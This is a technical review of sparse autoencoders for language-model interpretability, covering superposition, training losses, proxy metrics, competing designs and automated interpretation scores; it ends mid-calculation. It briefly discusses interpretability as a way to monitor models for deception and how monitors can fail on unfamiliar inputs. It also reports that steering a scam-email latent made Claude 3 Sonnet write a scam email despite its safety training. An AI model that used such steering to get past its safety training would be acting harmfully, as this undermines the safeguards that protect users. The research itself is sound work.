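# Sparse autoencoders: the metrics they were optimised for and their usefulness in practice

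## What a sparse autoencoder does and why its quality is hard to measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, to make that state readable. It rewrites the state as a sum of a few components drawn from a very large set, and researchers hope that each component stands for something a person can name. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) called the family of methods that includes SAEs the field's most popular way of breaking a network into parts without labelled data. Two months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had published one of the main open collections of SAEs, made the work a lower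 priority after poor results on practical tasks. Much of the argument since then has been about measurement. SAEs had been improving on the metrics researchers used, but it is not obvious that those metrics had much to do with usefulness.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of a single neuron, so the obvious way to interpret the network is to examine which inputs activate each neuron.

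This mostly goes badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a tiny one-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known image model has a neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. (How common they are is still in dispute, and some recent work finds neurons more readable than their reputation.)

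The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail. A feature here means a concept that the model itself represents. The hypothesis holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the model represents more features than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too, which is called interference. If most features are absent most of the time, interference is rare enough that the benefit of representing more features outweighs it.

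Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in small networks trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network that does this must have polysemantic neurons, because it has more feature directions than neurons to align them with.

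Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition, though. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and adds that methods like SAEs can find interpretable components where there is no superposition. Finding such components with an SAE is therefore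 weak evidence for superposition, the theory that motivated SAEs.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here the W's are matrices and the b's are vectors, all learned in training. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity. Early versions used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z corresponds to one component of the SAE, called a latent, and z normally has many more entries than x. Column i of W_dec is the direction of latent i, so x̂ is a weighted sum of latent directions plus a constant.

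Training minimises, on average over a great many activations,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy is given up for fewer active latents. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active per token, low. But a count is flat almost everywhere, which leaves the training algorithm no slope to follow, so the original method penalises the sum of the latents' strengths instead. An SAE could lower this penalty without switching off any latents by shrinking every strength and lengthening the decoder columns to match. Researchers prevent this by fixing the columns' length or by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its column. Later designs changed σ and the penalty but still balance accuracy against sparsity.

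No term in the loss measures meaning. The loss uses neither labelled text nor the model's output, and people look at what the latents respond to only after training.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

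### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two numbers and the model has three features, with directions spaced evenly around a circle:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation x = (2, 0) can be written as 2d₁, which is the code (2, 0, 0). It can also be written as 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃, the code (3, 1, 1), because the three directions sum to zero. Both codes reconstruct x exactly, as do infinitely many others, since two numbers don't determine three unknowns. The sparsity penalty separates these two codes because the strengths add up to 2 in the sparse one and 5 in the other.

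An encoder can find the sparse code in one step. If the rows of W_enc are the three directions and the biases are zero, multiplying W_enc by x gives (2, −1, −1). ReLU then sets the two negative numbers to zero, which leaves (2, 0, 0).

The encoder is less accurate when two features are present together. If the first two both have strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the same encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right latents are active, but at half their true strength, because each direction partly cancels the other. This same interference is why the approach depends on features being rare.

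### The hope of a complete list

People worried about AI safety were attracted by the prospect of a complete list of a model's features. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to "identify and enumerate over all features" of a model. With such a list, one could try to argue that a model contains no machinery for deliberate deception, which is a far stronger claim than that nobody has caught it deceiving. The list would also help with dangers no one had thought to test for. The essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes the resulting strategy as checking whether every feature is safe. It traces the strategy to *Toy Models of Superposition* and to *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), a note on what might become possible once superposition was solved. The essay doubts the strong assumptions about features that the strategy requires.

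Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the October 2023 public summary of its results on a one-layer model, was optimistic about monitoring and steering models from the inside, and described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science".

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for security holes in code, flattery, treacherous turns and biological weapons. They warned against reading much into this. A model trained on human writing has to represent lying to follow a novel, so a latent for lying doesn't show that the model lies. They also thought that they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist, even in the one layer they studied, and that finding the rest with the same method would take more computation than it took to train the model.

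That matters because the safety argument depends on the list being complete. A model may have a feature for deception even if the SAE has no latent for it. Barez and colleagues argue that a failed search of any readable substitute for a model's internals shows only that the substitute lacks the mechanism.

### No answer key

Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that no one can check directly whether an SAE has learned a language model's true features, because those features are unknown. A photo classifier is easy to test because someone knows which pictures show dogs. Templeton and colleagues called their own training loss "only a proxy for what we really are interested in, interpretability". They had no principled way to choose the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, or to tell afterwards whether they had chosen well.

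It isn't even clear what should count as a correct feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last but conceded that it was slightly circular. Two and a half years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition.

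The two-dimensional example shows why a lower loss doesn't prove that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses. Suppose d₁ means "red" and d₂ means "square", so that a red square incurs a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If we add a fourth latent pointing along d₁ + d₂, which also has length one, the SAE can reconstruct the same activation exactly using that latent alone at strength 1, which halves the penalty. The loss falls whether the SAE has discovered that the model treats red squares as a single concept or has added a latent for a combination that the model represents only as separate "red" and "square" concepts. Sharkey and colleagues describe broadly similar real cases and conclude that sparsity stops being a good proxy for interpretability when it is optimised hard enough.

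Mathematicians have shown that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, a method can recover those directions provided they are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think language models probably don't meet this condition, because their features are correlated and the features' directions overlap.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work and found none they trusted. One candidate measured the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together, but it didn't generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Instead, they read latents by eye, counted how many were alive and how often they fired, monitored the reconstruction error, and experimented on toy models whose features they had put there themselves. Because a toy model's features are known, researchers can check the SAE's latents against them. Chanin's 2026 audit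 uses a toy model with 16,384 known features. But a good score on a toy model carries over to a language model only to the extent that the artificial data resembles the real data.

### What researchers measure instead

Everyone therefore relies on substitutes, which fall into three kinds.

The scores that take the least compute are calculated on the SAE itself, without labels or judgements about meaning. The two basic ones are reconstruction error and L0. A third, loss recovered, is the share of the model's prediction ability that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. These scores are precise and quick to compute, which made them natural targets for improvement, but the red-square latent would pass all of them.

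Language models can also be used to evaluate latents. One model writes a description of a latent based on passages where it is active, and the same or another model uses that description to predict where else the latent will be active. The accuracy of those predictions is the autointerp score. This score at least concerns the latent's meaning, but a latent can have a clear description without playing any part in the computation of the model being studied.

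An SAE can also be tested on a downstream task, meaning one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. Sharkey and colleagues treat this as the most demanding test of an interpretability method, provided the researchers haven't picked tasks that favour it. Success is easy to understand, but failure can have several causes. The SAE may be too small or trained on the wrong kind of text, or the model may not use the categories the task is based on.

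Researchers often call any computable stand-in for SAE quality a proxy metric, and Chanin also applies the term to standardised tasks. It is still worth separating these tasks from other proxies, because a detector that catches more harmful requests is useful whether or not its latents match true features.

Most of the practical tests use a handful of common tools and ideas.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that detects one concept from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from texts with and without the concept, then fit a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. They need labelled examples and must choose the concept in advance. A **k-sparse probe** is similar but can use only k of an SAE's latents, so it tests whether the SAE has concentrated the concept in a few latents.

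**Steering.** Steering a model means changing its behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. Each column of an SAE's decoder is a candidate direction. When Templeton and colleagues artificially increased the activation of a latent for scam emails, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a scam email, which its safety training would ordinarily have prevented.

A **baseline** is a method that attempts the same job but is simpler or needs fewer resources. Without one, a success shows that SAEs can do something but gives no reason to prefer them. Templeton and colleagues ran a small comparison with directions built by subtracting the activations on a few negative examples from those on a few positive ones. In most cases these directions failed to steer the model, even where SAE latents had worked. However, so few examples make a weak baseline, and the researchers left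 open whether the advantage would matter in practice.

**Out-of-distribution testing.** Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differs in source or kind from the training data. For example, a detector trained on blunt requests for help with a crime might face requests written as fiction. OOD data is especially important for safety because the dangerous input is likely to be one that nobody collected in advance. A monitor may fail on such data without any sign that it has failed. Barez and colleagues point out that if the latents stop tracking the concept on unfamiliar inputs, the monitor misses what it was built to catch.

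## Reconstruction and sparsity as the measure of progress, 2023–2024

Between April and December 2024, researchers published at least four new SAE designs, judging each mainly by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations and how few latents it needed. The case for these measures came from superposition, which benefits a model only if its features are rarely active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore argued that one might recover the features by finding directions that can rebuild every activation as a sparse sum. If so, an SAE that rebuilds activations more accurately from fewer latents is probably closer to the features the model uses.

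### How the scores work

The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over N tokens:

MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

Its size depends on how large the model's activations happen to be. Researchers therefore usually divide it by the error they would get from always guessing the average activation, x̄. This gives the share of variance that the SAE fails to explain, and explained variance is the remainder:

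explained variance = 1 − Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

An SAE that always output x̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. L0 is an average count:

L0 = (1/N) Σ (number of latents with zᵢ > 0)

A reconstruction can have a low squared error and still lack something the model needs, because a small error may lie in a direction that later layers depend on. To check, researchers run the language model with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the real activations. They measure the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They compare this with the loss of the untouched model (the clean loss) and the loss when zeros replace the activations:

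loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − clean loss) / (loss with zeros − clean loss)

Suppose the clean loss is 3.0, zeroing the layer raises it to 11.0, and substituting the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.2. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/8.0, or 97.5%.

The score is this high largely because the scale starts at a loss of 11.0, which is roughly the loss of a model guessing at random among 60,000 tokens (ln 60,000). A model that ignored context and predicted tokens only by how common they are would score 50% if its loss were 7.0. Most of what makes a language model useful therefore affects only the last few points of the scale.

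*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small shortfall in recovered loss can be equivalent to a large cut in pretraining compute. An SAE with 16 million latents, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with it spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The researchers put the 98.2% in a footnote and argued that the comparison with compute was more natural.

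The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Then the rise from 3.0 to 3.2 in the example above is equivalent to dividing the training compute by (3.2/3.0)²⁰, or about 3.6. The compute figure doesn't fully describe the damage either, because it compares models only by their average loss. A large model with one degraded layer may lack different abilities from a smaller model with the same average loss.

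Loss recovered is also hard to compare between parts of a network. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues zeroed only a block of neurons, so information could still reach the output by another route. Gao and colleagues zeroed the residual stream, the running total through which each layer passes its results to the next, which does far more damage. An SAE that raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2 recovers 97.5% if zeroing raises the loss to 11.0, but only 80% if zeroing raises it to 4.0, even though the SAE adds 0.2 to the loss in both cases. Some later papers avoided the problem by reporting the increase in loss directly.

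### Drawing the frontier

Reconstruction and sparsity trade off against each other, so a score on one means little without the other. To compare designs, researchers choose a model, a layer and a number of latents, then train each design at several levels of sparsity. They plot each trained SAE with L0 on one axis and reconstruction quality on the other. The line joining a design's points is its reconstruction–sparsity frontier.

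One SAE beats another outright if it is at least as good on both sparsity and reconstruction and better on one of them. For example, an SAE with an L0 of 50 and 80% explained variance beats one with an L0 of 60 and 78%. Neither it nor an SAE with an L0 of 90 and 85% beats the other, because the first is sparser but reconstructs less accurately. To compare the designs of those two SAEs, a researcher has to train both designs at similar L0s. One design beats another on the frontier if it reconstructs more accurately at every L0 tested.

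The number of latents has to be held fixed because a larger set makes low error easier to achieve, whether or not the latents are any better. Gao and colleagues considered the extreme case of an SAE with infinitely many latents, which could assign one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, which no other SAE could beat on the frontier, but it would have found no structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. The frontier can be informative only somewhere between these extremes, and the plot doesn't show where.

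### Five ways to choose the active latents

The designs differ mainly in how the encoder selects the active latents. Suppose four latents receive the raw scores below on two tokens. Token A contains two features, and its two small scores are interference. Token B contains four features.

| Rule | Token A: 3.0, 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 | Token B: 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |
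| ReLU with biases lowered by 0.3 | 2.7, 0.7, 0, 0 | 1.7, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 |
| Gated or JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 3.0, 1.0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |
| TopK with k = 3 | 3.0, 1.0, 0.3, 0 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0 |
| BatchTopK with k = 3 | 3.0, 1.0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |

Bricken and colleagues used ReLU with an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the latents' strengths. ReLU removes only negative scores, so weak positive interference still counts towards L0. Training can remove this interference by lowering the encoder's biases, but that also lowers the strengths of latents that should be active.

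The penalty also reduces strengths when there is no interference, an effect called shrinkage. If an SAE with one latent of strength f has to reconstruct the number 1, its loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the loss is smallest when the SAE outputs ½, even though it could output 1 exactly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) used this example to motivate a new design in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

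They pointed out that the encoder has two jobs, deciding which latents are active and estimating how strong they are, and that only the decision needs a sparsity penalty. A Gated SAE therefore calculates two scores for each latent:

z = (1 if gate score > 0, otherwise 0) × ReLU(magnitude score)

The penalty applies only to the gate. Both scores use the same direction in activation space, with different scales and biases, so the design adds few parameters. The gate is a step function, so it provides no gradient for training. The researchers therefore added a training objective that uses the gate's positive scores to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. Each training step then required up to 50% more compute, so they gave the baseline ReLU SAEs 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair.

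Gated SAEs still had the better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity at every site the team tested in three models, the largest being Google's Gemma-7B. At many sites, they recovered the same loss with half as many active latents.

Removing shrinkage accounted for only a little of the Gated SAEs' advantage over ReLU SAEs. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a ReLU SAE's directions and relearned only the strengths, shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap remained. They concluded that Gated SAEs had learned better directions, which is a more interesting gain for interpretability than better strengths. They also acknowledged that pruning weakly active latents from the ReLU SAEs might have closed some of the gap.

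Gao and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty. Their TopK SAE, based on a 2013 design, keeps the k highest-scoring latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, and researchers can choose L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. To test for shrinkage, the team kept the latents each trained SAE selected and calculated the strengths that would best reconstruct the activation. On average, these were higher than the SAE's own strengths for ReLU but not for TopK. TopK's frontier was better than ReLU's and comparable to Gated's, and its advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents.

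The same work reduced the number of dead latents, which stay inactive over 10 million tokens. About 65% of the latents were dead in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% in experiments without countermeasures, but only 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE. For that SAE, they initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trained dead latents to predict the remaining error.

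JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. A Gated SAE whose two scores share directions calculates the same function, so only the training method was new. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalised L0, the number of active latents, even though a count normally has no slope that training can use. They solved this by using the average loss over many tokens. If a threshold rises slightly, a few scores that were just above it drop to zero. Each drop changes the reconstruction error a little and lowers the penalty by λ. The average loss therefore changes smoothly, and they could estimate its slope from the tokens whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

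On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU consistently beat Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK, while taking less compute to train than either. The researchers called it a "mild improvement". But JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents tended to be harder to interpret, which the frontier didn't measure. They made up less than 0.06% of the total, but the researchers thought that removing them might push JumpReLU's frontier back towards Gated's. If so, some of the measured gain came from latents that are hard to interpret.

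TopK still used the same number of latents on every token, however much there was to represent. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a batch of n tokens, keeping the n × k highest scores in the whole batch. In the table, both rules average three latents per token, but TopK keeps some interference on token A and drops a real feature on token B. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's code no longer depends on the rest of its batch. The trained SAE used one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

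BatchTopK achieved a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 Small, it also beat JumpReLU at every sparsity level. On Gemma, the comparison with JumpReLU depended on how reconstruction was measured. BatchTopK had a lower squared error at k = 16, 32 and 64, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at k = 16.

### What else the researchers looked at

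Researchers who used these scores mostly acknowledged their limits. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 latents and recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%, but they advised readers to take such figures with "a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would require more latents than the last. Not all of their latents were fully interpretable, so the percentage of loss recovered did not measure how much of the model's behaviour they understood.

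One member of Bricken's team rated latents and neurons, without knowing which were which, on how well a single explanation fitted each one's activity at different strengths. Ratings above 8 meant, very roughly, "quite interpretable". The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. This is strong evidence that SAE latents were easier to read than neurons in this small model, but collecting it took 412 judgements by hand.

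Templeton and colleagues relied more on the training loss. They found that SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, as long as the sparsity penalty was reasonable, and they used the loss to decide how long to train their largest SAE. But the same paper includes a counterexample from May 2024, before most of the new designs had appeared. To reduce shrinkage, the team tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off as strengths grow. The proxy metrics improved, but the latents became less interpretable "for unknown reasons". The paper reports this in one sentence in a list of limitations, with no data, so it is hard to know how large the effect was.

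The team also checked how well their SAEs covered particular topics. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. Neither explained variance nor L0 would show which concepts were missing.

Gao and colleagues wrote that improving the frontier was not "the end goal", and they built several other tests:

- They checked whether any single latent could identify known concepts, such as sentiment, using 61 labelled datasets.
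- They tested whether simple text patterns could predict when a latent would be active.
- They deleted latents one at a time and measured how many of the model's possible output tokens were affected.

SAEs with more latents generally did better on all three measures. The right L0 was much less clear. Allowing more active latents made them harder to describe with text patterns, but they matched known concepts better and had narrower effects, until L0 came close to the number of dimensions. The frontier does not help in choosing L0, since every point along a curve is equally on it.

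Gao and colleagues also tried to measure how much of a model people could explain, by replacing the latents' strengths with values predicted from explanations and checking the model's loss. Bricken and colleagues had considered something similar. They estimated that using a large language model to simulate 100,000 latents would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one passage of 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues made the test affordable by using simple text patterns as explanations, which limited it to what such patterns can capture. On GPT-2 Small, these patterns explained more than knowing which pairs of tokens tend to occur together, and larger, sparser SAEs did better.

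Differences between the designs were much less clear in human ratings than on the reconstruction–sparsity frontier. In the Gated study, blinded raters judged 342 latents as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not. Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than ReLU latents on a scale from 0 to 2 (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded only that the two were comparable, and called their computable metrics "imperfect proxies". In the JumpReLU study, 405 ratings showed no clear difference between JumpReLU, TopK and Gated. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test interpretability directly, but expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK ones because the designs were similar.

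Researchers set out to improve the frontier between reconstruction and sparsity, and mostly checked interpretability to make sure they hadn't damaged it. With a few hundred ratings, a finding of "no clear difference" could miss a modest gain or loss in interpretability.

### Why the frontier was attractive

Reconstruction and sparsity were appealing partly because they could be measured on enough data to detect small differences between designs. The JumpReLU team scored each SAE on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, about two million tokens in all, without anyone having to read them. The same team's human study had five ratings per SAE. A researcher with a new idea could expect a clear result on reconstruction and sparsity within one round of training, but would probably get an ambiguous one from human raters.

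Researchers could also use the scores without agreeing on what a feature is. Two researchers could disagree about whether a latent for "red square" was a discovery or an artefact and still agree on its SAE's explained variance. The scores also improved steadily with scale, which made SAE research look like ordinary machine learning. Templeton and colleagues found that their training loss fell roughly as a power law as compute increased. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* listed "smooth and predictable scaling" among the method's strengths.

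The scores were only partly comparable across papers, because papers used different models, layers and versions of the reconstruction score. Teams usually retrained their rivals' designs and compared them under their own conditions. Even then, L0 could be hard to match. Bussmann and colleagues criticised the JumpReLU study for directly comparing SAEs with significantly different L0s, which happened because JumpReLU's training at the time gave no way to set L0 exactly. Still, anyone could retrain a rival design and calculate its scores, whereas repeating a human study meant finding new raters, who might apply different standards.

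None of this shows that a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity made SAEs better at what people wanted them for. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how well even their interpretability ratings correlated with usefulness on downstream tasks, and they called for evaluations closer to those tasks.

### A change that worsened reconstruction and improved other scores

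In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, which first appeared in November 2025, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) found a simple way to separate reconstruction from other measures of quality. Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and their components are correlated. Whitening removes both properties by subtracting the average activation, rotating the data so that its main directions of variation line up with the axes, and rescaling each axis to have the same variance. Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs on whitened activations, then reversed the transformation before measuring reconstruction, so the scores still referred to the model's original activations.

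They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs, with and without whitening, on the small models Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and scored them with SAEBench, a public suite of tests. Besides reconstruction, they reported three measures. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that can use only one latent. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the latents for one concept leaves the detection of other concepts intact. Higher scores are better on every measure.

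| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The TopK columns are the cleaner test because k fixes L0, whereas with ReLU the same penalty can produce a different L0 once the data has been rescaled. Whitening made the TopK SAEs' reconstruction less accurate at the same sparsity. Yet single-latent classifiers became 5.5 percentage points more accurate, and the other two measures showed no significant change. Choosing between these SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity would have meant rejecting the ones that were better at isolating known concepts.

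Sarawatula and Klindt report much larger gains for ReLU, including a 372% increase in targeted probe perturbation. But that increase is from a baseline near zero, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below ordinary TopK SAEs on both deletion tests. TopK SAEs also had better reconstruction scores, so reconstruction and the deletion tests favoured the same design, even though the frontier was misleading about whitening.

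Their explanation is that sparsity can be a misleading guide when the data is correlated. In a two-dimensional simulation with known true directions, the sparsest solutions were the closest to the truth only after whitening. They suggest that reconstruction suffers because whitening gives every direction equal importance, including directions that may contain only noise. The experiments covered one middle layer in each of two small models, so it isn't yet clear how far this applies to large ones. The result fits an earlier SAEBench finding that Matryoshka SAEs, which have a nested design, scored best on several other measures despite a worse reconstruction–sparsity frontier.

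## Language models as judges of interpretability, 2023–2026

The human studies of 2024 each covered only a few hundred latents, but an SAE can have millions. Researchers therefore used language models to interpret latents instead, and the autointerp score became the usual evidence that an SAE's latents are interpretable.

### From description to score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI. They applied it to neurons, but it works the same way for latents:

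1. Run the model over a large body of text and record where the latent is active.
2. Show a language model (the explainer) some of the passages that activate the latent, and ask it for a short description of the pattern.
3. Give the description to a language model (the scorer), along with other passages. Ask it to predict where the latent is active, then compare its predictions with the record.

In the original version, called simulation, the scorer predicts the strength of the activity at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths. If the real strengths on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 2, 6 and 0, the correlation is 0.94. Halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because correlation does not depend on scale.

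OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 and to score the descriptions. Most descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did, so a low score could mean either that the neuron had no simple pattern or that GPT-4 had missed it.

### Detection, fuzzing and the cost of scoring

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, proposed two simpler tests. In **detection**, the scorer reads a mixture of passages and picks out those that activate the latent anywhere. In **fuzzing**, every passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer picks out the passages where the marked tokens activate the latent. A description that identifies the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse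 on detection.

EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Its price list allowed for only five test passages per latent. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a fuller study from the same group, gave prices for 100 passages per latent:

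| Cost of scoring 100,000 latents | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs probabilities that companies selling access to the best closed models didn't provide, so the choice with Claude was between about $6,000 and $219,000. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million latents at $200, whereas testing those descriptions by detection would cost $5,880 at the Llama prices above.

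### Easy tests and misleading descriptions

A description of a latent can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers all of these cases but also many where the latent is inactive, while "'stop' after 'don't'" leaves out the cases after "won't".

Random test passages rarely reveal that the broad description is too broad. Suppose that one passage in 2,000 contains "stop" and one in 20,000 contains "don't stop" or "won't stop". If a detection test uses 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones, there is only about a 2% chance that any of the random ones contains "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, so the broad description will usually get a perfect score. But if someone used it to search a large body of text, nine out of ten of the matching passages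 would be wrong.

EleutherAI recognised this problem and tried harder tests. In one, a language model wrote new passages to fit each description, and for a significant fraction of the descriptions, none of the passages activated the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) includes a stricter test in which people choose between a passage that strongly activates the latent and one with a similar meaning that doesn't activate it at all.

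Paulo and colleagues found that when the explainer was given only examples with the strongest activations, its descriptions were concise and specific but worked less well on weaker activations. If the test passages also come only from the strongest activations, the score won't reflect this weakness.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions from the OpenAI study in two ways. They checked whether a neuron was active on all and only the text that matched its description, and whether intervening on the neuron affected the model as the description implied. They reported high error rates and little or no causal effect, even for GPT-4's highest-confidence descriptions.

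Conversely, a latent with a clear function can score badly if its description covers only the text that activates it. EleutherAI found a latent in a small Pythia model that was active on a mix of prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation. The passages had nothing obvious in common, but the latent made the model more likely to produce "she", "her" and "herself". Paulo and colleagues therefore tried scoring descriptions by how well they matched the text a model wrote after an intervention on the latent. These scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some latents that seem meaningless under ordinary autointerp probably aren't.

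### Why frequency matters

An SAE's overall interpretability score is usually a plain average of the scores for a random sample of its latents. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticised this method because it gives a latent that is active on one token in ten the same weight as one active on one token in ten thousand. They made this criticism in the same post that reported their disappointing experiment on detecting harmful intent.

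Consider an invented SAE with 10,000 latents. Of these, 9,900 score 0.9 and are each active on 0.01% of tokens. The other 100 score 0.2 and are each active on 10%. If sᵢ is the score of latent i and fᵢ is the share of tokens on which it is active, then:

plain mean = (9,900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.2) / 10,000 = 0.893

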